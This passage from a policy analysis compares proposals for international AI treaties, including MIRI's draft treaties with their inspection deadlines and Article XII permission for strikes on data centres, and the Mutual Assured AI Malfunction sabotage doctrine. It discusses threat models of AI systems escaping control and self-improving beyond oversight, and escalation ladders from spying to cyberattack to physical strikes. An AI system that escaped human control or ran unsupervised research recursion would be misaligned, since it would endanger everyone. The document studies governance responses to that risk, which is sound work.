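- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody could build the system until better safety methods had reduced the risk.

A state would break the protocol if it allowed a system of unacceptable risk anywhere under its effective control without international authorisation, failed to enforce the common standards, or refused to cooperate with verification.

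A scientific commission would assess the risks, and an agency would monitor states and recommend how members should respond to noncompliance. An adjudicator would settle disputes and could recommend penalties. The protocol's own council would then make the political decision on sanctions.

This arrangement gives the Security Council no part in the decision, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say who would sit on the new council or how it would vote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, is more specific. Article III of its draft treaty reserves five of the fifteen seats on an executive council for the Security Council's permanent members. If the protocol's council worked by consensus, the United States or China could block sanctions against itself as easily as in the Security Council. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also say that governments could adapt existing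 bodies instead of creating new ones, so a later negotiation could give the role back to the Security Council.

Under one proposed rule, regulators would rely on the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range if scientists disagreed about how dangerous a system was. An accused government could not defend itself simply by pointing to uncertainty. But it could still argue for accepting more risk, because the council would also set the thresholds between the four levels.

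The paper leaves enforcement unfinished mainly for speed. It says dangerous systems might arrive within a few years and suggests that governments could agree sooner if they left the additional institutions to the protocols. It also says that the duties and the procedures for monitoring and enforcing them need more research and discussion. But it acknowledges that states will have strong incentives to break their commitments, which is a reason to settle enforcement before anyone relies on the treaty.

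### What happened to earlier framework conventions

The ozone treaties show that this approach can work. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol added limits in 1987 and restricted trade in those chemicals with states that stayed outside it. In 1995 its members found that Russia would miss its deadline for ending production, and they restricted its exports of the chemicals over its objection. Russia could not use its Security Council veto to block this, because the protocol's members made the decision themselves. Other governments also helped pay to close the Russian factories, which stopped production in 2000.

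The climate treaties are a less encouraging precedent. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Under rules they agreed later, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus another 30 per cent of it, in the next period. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, before any penalty could apply.

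AI is probably closer to the climate case than to the ozone case. Manufacturers could replace most ozone-damaging chemicals at a modest cost, but neither the United States nor China has a substitute for frontier AI. A two-year gap between convention and protocol might be acceptable on the timetable Cass-Beggs and colleagues have in mind, but a five-year gap could be too long.

### National institutes as judges

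Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could keep training large models as long as the risks stayed acceptable. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in several countries, would set a compute threshold (earlier proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations) and examine every model above it. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure its development paused.

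The proposal describes only one step, the pause. It makes states responsible for enforcing the pause but names no body to decide whether a state has failed to do so, and it sets no penalty for failure. It suggests that an international institution might carry out inspections, because this could reduce suspicion between governments.

Under this treaty, a government might not need a veto to protect its own developers. According to the paper, each institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. American and Chinese institutes, for example, would each judge their own country's models. An institute under political pressure could find a model's risk acceptable, and there would then be no violation to refer.

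The proposal is also unclear about what happens when an institute cannot determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, but states have to act only if the institutes determine that it does. The British institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so such cases could be common. A treaty could resolve them by requiring a pause whenever an institute remained unconvinced, much as the IAEA's Board can refer Iran to the Security Council over nuclear material that inspectors cannot verify.

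In other respects this treaty would be stricter than most. Unlike the certification scheme, it would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It would make no exception for an international laboratory. According to the proposal, the treaty could work only if the United States and China both joined.

The summary *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the proposal as the "contours of a possible treaty". It leaves the details to further research, including how to calculate the threshold, test models and verify what chips are doing. It also says that governments and the public may act only after AI has caused visible harm, and calls for companies to report incidents in the meantime. The break-ins of 2026 only partly fit that expectation, because governments discussed them at the Security Council but did not accept binding limits.

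The need for more research is a good reason to leave a compute threshold blank, since a number chosen today might soon be wrong. It is a weaker reason to leave out the voting rule, because better tests would not resolve whether the United States should be able to block a finding against itself. Governments could negotiate that now, and might find it easier before either leading state has a violation to defend.

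### If restraint is in both states' interest

An agreement would need less enforcement if both leading states wanted to comply with it. Legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they hold that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independent auditors can check.

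How far audits could replace penalties depends on what each government wants most. If each would rather see both sides stop than win the race, a situation game theorists call an assurance game, it will hold back as long as it knows the other is doing so too. Compliance would then depend mainly on reliable audits, and a referral to the Security Council would add little.

If each government would most like to race ahead while the other holds back, they face a prisoner's dilemma: both have a reason to cheat, even though both would be better off if neither did. Restraint can still last if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats loses the other's later cooperation. But the other state has to discover the cheating while it can still respond. A state might accept losing future cooperation if a secret training run gave it a lasting lead.

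American policy currently looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, since the administration prefers a technological lead to negotiated limits. A serious accident might change that view. Otherwise, an agreement would need penalties that would deter Washington from cheating and that Washington could not block.

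## Two draft treaties against superintelligence: moving the veto and authorising force

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two draft treaties meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives all five permanent members of the UN Security Council a seat on the council that judges violations, but gives none of them a veto. The November version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts with a council of two, the United States and China, and lets either block the council's decisions. Under both drafts, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may use force to stop them without waiting for a vote, so no government could block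 this penalty.

The drafters offer the texts as illustrations and concede in the September version that they are not well versed in international law.

### What counts as a violation

Both drafts ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance and accept supervision. Owners must move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a declared building that inspectors can monitor. Members must also restrict research that would make AI much more capable or much harder to monitor.

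The drafters define superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that before a model exists, so Article II presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. An accuser has to show that a run took place and how large it was, which is much easier than proving intent.

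The presumption also covers much ordinary work. The September draft notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Once the treaty took effect, a company that repeated one of those training runs without permission would be legally presumed to be trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity.

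### The September draft: seats without vetoes

The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Its fifteen-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten states that the full membership elects for two-year terms. Under Article III, each council member has one vote, and a simple majority decides whether a state has violated the treaty and whether inspectors may visit a suspected site. A two-thirds majority is required to appoint or dismiss the Director-General or to allow exceptions to the training limits.

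The quorum is also two-thirds, or ten members. If all five permanent members stayed away, the ten elected states could still meet and decide, but only if all of them attended. The five could therefore prevent a quorum by persuading one elected state to stay away too. A permanent member acting alone would need five other members to stay away, which is much harder to arrange.

With all fifteen members present and voting, a finding against the United States would need eight votes. Eight of the ten elected members could pass it even if the other four permanent members sided with the United States. Article III does not specify whether a majority means a majority of the whole Council or of those voting. The drafters write that they followed the IAEA's voting procedures, which count those present and voting. On that reading, a boycott by the permanent members would lower the threshold from eight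 votes to six.

The accused state may vote on its own case because the draft does not require it to abstain. One vote in fifteen seldom decides the outcome, but a great power can also put pressure on the elected members. The annex on distributing their seats has not been written.

The majority rule would be hard to remove, because changing the voting procedures requires an amendment and any member can defeat an amendment by rejecting it. A permanent member could regain its veto only if every other member agreed.

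The United States and China are unlikely to both accept this. The drafters gave the five permanent members seats because they think the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed without those states as central partners, but that treaty let the five keep their nuclear weapons. China might find a majority vote easier to accept than the United States would, because elected seats allocated by region would go mostly to developing countries, where China usually finds support.

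### The November draft: two members and two vetoes

In September, the drafters recognised that a central agency needs a lot of trust, and they mentioned a narrower treaty between the United States and China as an alternative. They wrote that treaty in November. It replaces the agency's secretariat with a Coalition Technical Body, supervised by a two-member Council.

| | September draft | November draft |
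|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | Five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Finding a violation | Majority | Both must agree |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority | Both must agree |
| Approving a run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The agency; 30 days' silence means yes, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
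| Keeping an emergency change to the limits after 30 days | Majority | Either can veto |
| Amending the treaty | Any member can block | The Council alone, by consensus |
| Paying the regular budget | All members | Council members |

The effect of the November vetoes depends on whether a project is declared. If an American company declares a training run, a Chinese inspector can stop it by refusing to sign, but if the company hides the run, China cannot send inspectors to look for it unless the United States agrees. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore have a strong incentive to do so in secret.

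MIRI's remedy, in Article X, is to have the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence agencies. The technical body must pass on everything it learns to both, and neither country may interfere with the other's satellites or other remote monitoring. China could then conclude that the United States had cheated without a Council decision, just as neither side needed one under the START treaties. But it could not get an official finding, which other governments might want before they joined in sanctions.

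Both drafts take away Russia's power to protect a violator. Russia would have one vote in fifteen under the September text. It would have no vote under the November text unless the United States and China admitted it to the Council. They might have to, because the Security Council's other permanent members will join the agreement only if it suits their security and economic interests. The November draft therefore leaves the Council's membership to negotiation. The Council acts by consensus, so each new member would gain a veto. If Russia, France and Britain all joined, any of the five permanent members could block action in the Council, just as they can in the Security Council.

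Other states would have little say. The Council could invite some of them to its debates, but they could not vote, and the United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone. A member that objected could withdraw only after giving twelve months' notice, and would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

The drafters do not expect governments to sign soon. Their plan begins with joint declarations, followed by secure channels between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Neither government has published any commitment to limit training, a later step in the plan.

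### One complaint, from suspicion to inspection

Suppose Brazil suspects that the United States is training a forbidden model at a secret site. Both drafts set the same deadlines in Articles X and XI:

1. Brazil notifies the United States, the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours.
3. It must explain itself within five days.
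4. If the explanation does not settle the matter, Brazil can ask the Council to examine the case and order a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The Council has no deadline for its vote.
5. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the United States must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.

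If the Council voted as soon as the five days were up, inspectors could enter on the sixth day. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled the procedure, is slower, allowing ten days for the explanation alone. But a run on 10,000 H100 chips would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about three days, and one on 100,000 chips would be about twenty times over the limit when the inspectors arrived. The drafters accept that even five days may be too long.

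If Brazil had credible information, it could save time by requesting an inspection at once under Article X. It would then wait only for the Council's vote and the 24 hours. Under the November draft, the United States could block the inspection at that vote.

Under the September draft, a majority could outvote a state that opposed being inspected, but that state could still obstruct the inspection, because both it and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The proposed agency is supposed to keep lists of people whom members have already accepted, but the draft has no procedure for a state that accepts nobody, or only inspectors it expects to be lenient. The IAEA met this problem in September 2023, when Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed.

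The Chemical Weapons Convention has better rules for rejecting inspectors and for starting challenge inspections. A state may reject an inspector when the OPCW first proposes to list that person, but it may not remove anyone from a team once it has notice of a visit. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The MIRI drafts copied the challenge inspection but require the Council to vote to start one. They also cap inspections at 20 a year in any one country, a low number for a country with as many data centres as the United States. The Council can raise the cap, by majority in one draft and by consensus in the other.

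The stricter chemical rules have had little practical use, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another formally even when the procedure favours the accuser.

### The Council's penalties

If the Council finds a violation, Article XI allows it to:

- require more monitoring or tighter restrictions on the state's AI activities;
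- require the state to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that members take Protective Actions.

The Council can order a state to accept monitors or hand over chips, but the state would have to carry out the order itself. Sanctions and Protective Actions depend on other governments' decisions. The drafters add in their commentary that the Council could take its recommendations to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as the OPCW can. This optional step is the closest either text comes to an IAEA-style referral.

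### Protective Actions

Article XII applies if all of this fails or takes too long. If a member has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to, it may take Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware and facilities. The target need not be a treaty member.

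Force is meant to be a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state should first try other measures, such as trade or economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Article XII lists these only as examples, so a state may not need to go to the Council at all, and if it does, it does not need the Council's agreement. Even if a permanent member vetoed every resolution on the subject, states would still be permitted to act under Article XII.

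Article XII does not require a finding by the treaty's own Council either, so the state that wants to use force judges the evidence for itself. A single participant could also trigger the Iran snapback, but that restored sanctions the Security Council had already agreed on, whereas Article XII would let one government decide to bomb another country's data centre.

To guard against abuse, the force must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. It must not serve as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or seizing resources. As soon as security permits, the attacking state must publish a statement of its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It must stop when the agency certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the owners have verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when the attacking state itself decides that the threat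 has passed.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. A majority could condemn an American strike under the September text, but the United States could block that finding under the November text. It could then attack a third country on weak evidence and never face an official judgment.

### Self-defence before an attack

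Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The drafters argue that superintelligence threatens everyone on such a scale, and so quickly, that self-defence may have to come first. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. Middle East Eye sets out three positions, drawing on the legal scholar Marko Milanovic:

- **Self-defence after an attack.** This is the strict reading of Article 51.
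- **Anticipatory self-defence.** A state may act first if an attack is imminent.
- **Preventive self-defence.** A state may act against a danger that could develop later.

Anticipatory self-defence has a long history outside the Charter. Karnavas, in *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN*, traces it to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, which produced the test that the threat must leave "no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Preventive self-defence has much less support, and Milanovic says in a Middle East Eye report that most international lawyers consider it "legally untenable".

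The closest precedents concern nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed anticipatory self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, as recounted in *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Lawyers disagreed more about Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. The institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends the strikes as a response to an imminent attack, while its *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) finds that they were not lawful self-defence.

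Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* takes a position between these. It accepts that a state may not attack a weapons programme merely because the weapons might be used one day, but it treats the strikes as an escalation in a war that Iran and Israel were already fighting. That argument would not help a government that wanted to bomb a data centre in a country it was at peace with.

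The most promising test for MIRI's purposes allows a state to act early if it has reached its last opportunity to prevent an attack. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, explains that in Iran's case this would require leaders who had irrevocably committed themselves to a nuclear attack once they could carry one out, and no other feasible way to stop them. A large training run could meet the requirement about opportunity, because nobody may be able to stop a superintelligence after it exists, but it would rarely meet the requirement about intent. MIRI's main fear is that developers will lose control of a system they hoped to profit from, and a government that hosts such a project is reckless but has not decided to attack anyone.

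International law has a separate plea of necessity for a state that breaks a rule to escape a grave and imminent peril. This plea fits an accident better than self-defence does, but it cannot excuse aggression.

The standard advice to a government in this position is to go to the Security Council. A panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan gave that advice in 2004, in a passage reproduced by Iranians.Global. The panel argued that the Council can authorise preventive action if the evidence for it is good, and that if the Council refuses, there will "by definition" be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. Neither assumption is safe for AI, because a permanent member with a veto may be running the project, and the training might finish within weeks.

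### What the treaty could authorise

Governments cannot settle the question by agreeing among themselves that such strikes are self-defence, because under Article 103 the Charter's ban on force would override any such treaty. The treaty may also be void. UN human rights experts quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* count the ban on initiating force among the peremptory rules of international law, which invalidate any treaty that conflicts with them.

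Consent would be a better basis for strikes on members. A government can invite foreign forces onto its territory, and a state that signed Article XII would have accepted in advance that others might destroy its illegal chips. Members also promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or retaliate for them. Lawyers dispute whether consent given years earlier still counts when the current government objects.

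Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. In a 1960 treaty, Cyprus allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to take action solely to restore the Cypriot constitutional order. Turkey invoked the clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and Turkish troops are still there. The treaty's limit on the purpose of intervention was about as clear as the limits in Article XII, and no body had the power to enforce it.

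Consent cannot justify an attack on a state that never joined. A treaty creates no obligations for outsiders, so a non-member could treat a strike as an armed attack, defend itself and ask its allies to help. The same applies to a state that has withdrawn, although both drafts say that it remains subject to Protective Actions. The drafters cite resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that resolution bound North Korea as a member of the UN and did not authorise force.

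Several of the drafters' other precedents have the same weakness. Chapter VII itself, the Security Council's sanctions on Iran and the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s all depended on the Council. The precedents that did not are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, and the air strikes of 2025. These show that states will act without the Council's permission, but not that international law allows them to.

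The permanent members could supply the legal authority by passing a Chapter VII resolution when they ratified the treaty. It would authorise force whenever the agency's Council found a serious violation, including by non-members. Repealing it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. As with the Iran snapback, all five would have to accept this once, at the start. An authorisation this hard to repeal is also dangerous. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq partly by reviving a Security Council authorisation from 1990, which nobody could cancel over their vetoes.

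### Dealing with states that stay out

MIRI expects that members would rarely need to use force against outsiders. In a post on the website LessWrong, it says members would first use benefits and trade restrictions to persuade other countries to join. Members would get supervised access to shared computing power, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Members would cut off non-members' access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and ban imports of their AI services.

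This is chip supply denial with a much larger group of suppliers, and it would probably work against most countries if the United States and China both took part. It would take effect slowly, so Protective Actions would matter most against a state that already had a large stock of chips when it refused to join or decided to leave.

Taiwan, the main chipmaker, needs its own arrangement because many governments do not recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

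### Why the drafters wrote it down

Most arms control treaties do not mention the possibility that one member will bomb another. The drafters considered leaving it implicit too, but they regard deterrence as central to the treaty, and a threat deters better when everyone knows what would trigger it. They particularly want to deter governments that expect to gain from superintelligence and do not share their fear of it. Writing the clause out also let them attach conditions to the use of force.

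MIRI's *Summary* of the November draft presents the whole agreement as a way to avert military conflict. On this view, governments that understand the danger will consider attacking one another's AI projects with or without a treaty. Inspections, hearings and an orderly way to withdraw would give them other options, and the deadlines are short so that governments can wait for a ruling without too much risk.

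The argument is more persuasive about the inspections and deadlines, which would be useful even without Article XII, than about the permission to use force. A government that sincerely feared extinction would not need permission, but one that wanted to cripple a rival's industry could use the treaty to justify its attack as protective. The presumption about intent would help such a government, since it would only have to point to a training run slightly over the limit. A safer clause would allow force only after a finding by the agency's Council, except in emergencies, which the Council would have to confirm within days.

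The proposals are a long way from winning support. Scher (2025), one of the drafters, acknowledged in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that many people would find them "very crazy". He also identified two technical weaknesses, which are that small data centres are hard to find and a ban on research is hard to verify. Evidence of a hidden data centre or banned research would often be ambiguous, so a government might have to choose between bombing a site on suspicion and leaving it alone.

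### Force against a nuclear power

Iran's refusal to let inspectors back into the bombed sites shows how force can damage verification even when the target has no nuclear weapons. A country whose data centres were attacked would probably expel the agency's inspectors and scatter its remaining chips among buildings that are harder to find.

An attack on China or the United States would also risk nuclear war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study by the research organisation RAND, examines when the race might tempt states to strike first. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it at a hostile rival's mercy, and believes that preventing this by force is worth the consequences. A government that believed in superintelligence could easily expect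 such a shift. The prospect of nuclear retaliation should normally deter an attack, but it might not deter leaders who were convinced that the alternative was extinction.

The promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep in this case. It covers only "measured" actions, and a government under attack would have minutes to judge whether the incoming missile strike was measured. It might not know whether the missiles were aimed at its data centres or its nuclear forces.

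Other parts of the treaty would make strikes easier. Each member must gather its chips into a limited number of declared buildings, and the drafters note that this would help others destroy them if the member persisted in a violation. A cautious government might see the register of sites as a list of targets. The September commentary mentions a suggestion that members build data centres away from cities. The treaty does not require this, because data centres are already commonly near cities and the drafters think attackers could probably shut them down without much collateral damage.

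Withdrawal could also start a crisis. A permanent member that gave notice would have twelve months to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under foreign supervision. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would refuse, and the others would then have to decide whether to attack before it was ready.

Article XII therefore amounts to a threat of war against the United States or China, as the Baruch Plan's penalties did against the Soviet Union. The drafters mention less dangerous options that they left out to keep the text simple. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's data centres. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences, or members could place their most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. *International Agreements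 to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that governments will not have such controls, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. A switch could also be misused, but using it would not require one nuclear power to fire missiles at another.

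## Threatened sabotage in place of an agency: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. MAIM can begin without an agreement, whereas MIRI's draft treaties would permit force as a last resort under one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect the other to destroy it in return.

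### How the threat is supposed to work

A government has two reasons to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control, the system endangers everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a powerful state would sabotage the project before either could happen, and that a rival that expected this would have less reason to start.

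Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months may not matter much while progress is steady, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a recursion could put one country so far ahead that its rivals would never catch up.

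The threatened responses become more severe in stages:

1. A state spies on the rival's project.
2. It slows the project by covert sabotage.
3. It attacks the project openly by cyber means.
4. It attacks data centres or other AI facilities physically.
5. It widens the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The early stages also serve as warnings that give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threat believable because frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and because security at most laboratories is lax.

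Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states already have the motive and the means to sabotage each other's AI projects, so they propose ways to make this less dangerous. They want governments to explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that run ordinary consumer services, to avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and to accept inspections, perhaps carried out with the help of AI.

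The nuclear comparison is loose. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM is closer to what the United States has done to Iran's nuclear programme.

### Who judges, and who is left out

Under MAIM, each government uses its own intelligence to decide whether a rival has gone too far. No agency has to find noncompliance or refer the case to the Security Council, so the Council never votes on the penalty and nobody can veto it. China and the United States could each threaten the other with sabotage, and few other AI proposals include a penalty that could reach both countries.

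The veto would still protect the attacker afterwards. The Council was able to condemn Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor because the United States chose not to veto the resolution. If the United States or China sabotaged a data centre in a third country, it could veto any resolution condemning the attack.

Without inspectors' findings, other governments would have to rely on the attacker's word, probably based on secret intelligence. The accused state would get no hearing and might not know what it had done wrong, because a state practising MAIM sets its own limit and can change it.

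Weaker states would lose the most if threats of sabotage took the place of an agency. An AI that escaped control would endanger Brazilians as much as Americans. Brazil could bring a complaint to an agency, but it could hardly sabotage an American laboratory. States that Brazil could not threaten in return could also attack its data centres.

Russia's position would be different because it has little frontier AI to lose and considerable means of disrupting other countries' AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack.

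### Where the red line would be

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, adds that drawing the line at full recursion, when AI carries out AI research on its own, is dangerously late because rivals might not have time to notice and respond. Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of such research, is also difficult, because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and often make it much more capable after its initial training.

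Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive, but no rival seems eager to test the threshold.

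Vagueness works better in that example than it would for AI. A state that shuts down another country's power grid knows it is committing a hostile act, but the leading AI companies do AI research every day. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably already visible in AI developers' use of coding agents. If they are right, the companies are approaching the proposed red line gradually, much as the critics expected. Neither the US nor China has said publicly where it would draw such a line.

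### What a rival can see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes a state can make when it relies on its own intelligence. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a new design that made them matter less. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed much more cheaply than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

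Arnold also points out that states would have to watch several laboratories at once, some with many sites, and that spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Under MAIM, they argue, states that fear sabotage at least have a reason to let others see what they are doing.

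Abecassis finds this circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but the threat isn't credible if a state needs those inspections to detect what it is threatening to punish. It would have to threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects, and governments would resist that as blackmail. States can probably detect some activity without inspections, however, since satellites can find a very large data centre and intelligence services can learn more from inside. A state could begin with a crude threat and bargain for better information, but until it got that information it would be especially likely to attack the wrong project.

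### Whether sabotage would stop anything

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr later restated the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could rebuild data centres, spread training across many sites or move it underground.

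A little evidence suggests that sabotage slows a programme without ending it. Abecassis cites an estimate that the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects repeatedly, and both projects carried on more slowly. The exercises are a small sample, but if sabotage only causes delay, it may not deter a government that expects superintelligence to make it permanently secure. To deter that government, a rival would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, with a greater risk of war.

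Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. It could push a rival towards safer methods, and the rival would have to spend heavily on protection. If the rival fortified everything and refused to talk, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

If sabotage fails against a well-protected AI project, the next steps are likely to be military. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

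MAIM therefore works best if governments leave their most important laboratories somewhat exposed. Delaney accordingly includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour. But weak security also helps criminals and terrorists steal models, and *Superintelligence Strategy* elsewhere recommends that governments prevent such theft.

The saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja offer essentially the same threat as proof that vague red lines work, but it could equally deter China from sabotaging an American project.

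### Reasons to strike early

Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could defeat any later attack. The threat of sabotage would then no longer work, so a worried rival would want to act well before that point. Arnold describes how this worry could reinforce itself, since each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to success and so considers attacking first. The RAND commentary called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

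*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two kinds of standoff mathematically. For nuclear weapons, let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage if the strike fails, and I the cost of acting. Striking first is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose that I is 1 and D is 100. Victory then needs to be worth about 12 to justify a first strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, and 910 to justify one with a 10 per cent chance. Submarines and other forces that would survive an attack keep π, the chance of success, low, so each side is safer waiting.

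In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), waiting brings no such safety. A winner that controls its AI dominates the loser completely, while a winner that fails to control it brings disaster on both. Each side therefore has a strong reason to move first. MAIM would let the trailing state retaliate before the race ends, but only while its sabotage could still succeed. This deadline creates the pressure Mazarr describes.

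Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence would create these pressures with or without MAIM, and that gradual escalation gives governments time to talk. This reply is fair if governments would otherwise attack without warning, but weaker if they would otherwise do nothing, because an official doctrine of sabotage might then lead them to commit it.

Rendall and colleagues think governments are quite likely to do nothing. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that appears harmless. But the researchers think a government that saw an intelligence explosion under way might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

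### An estimate and two alternatives

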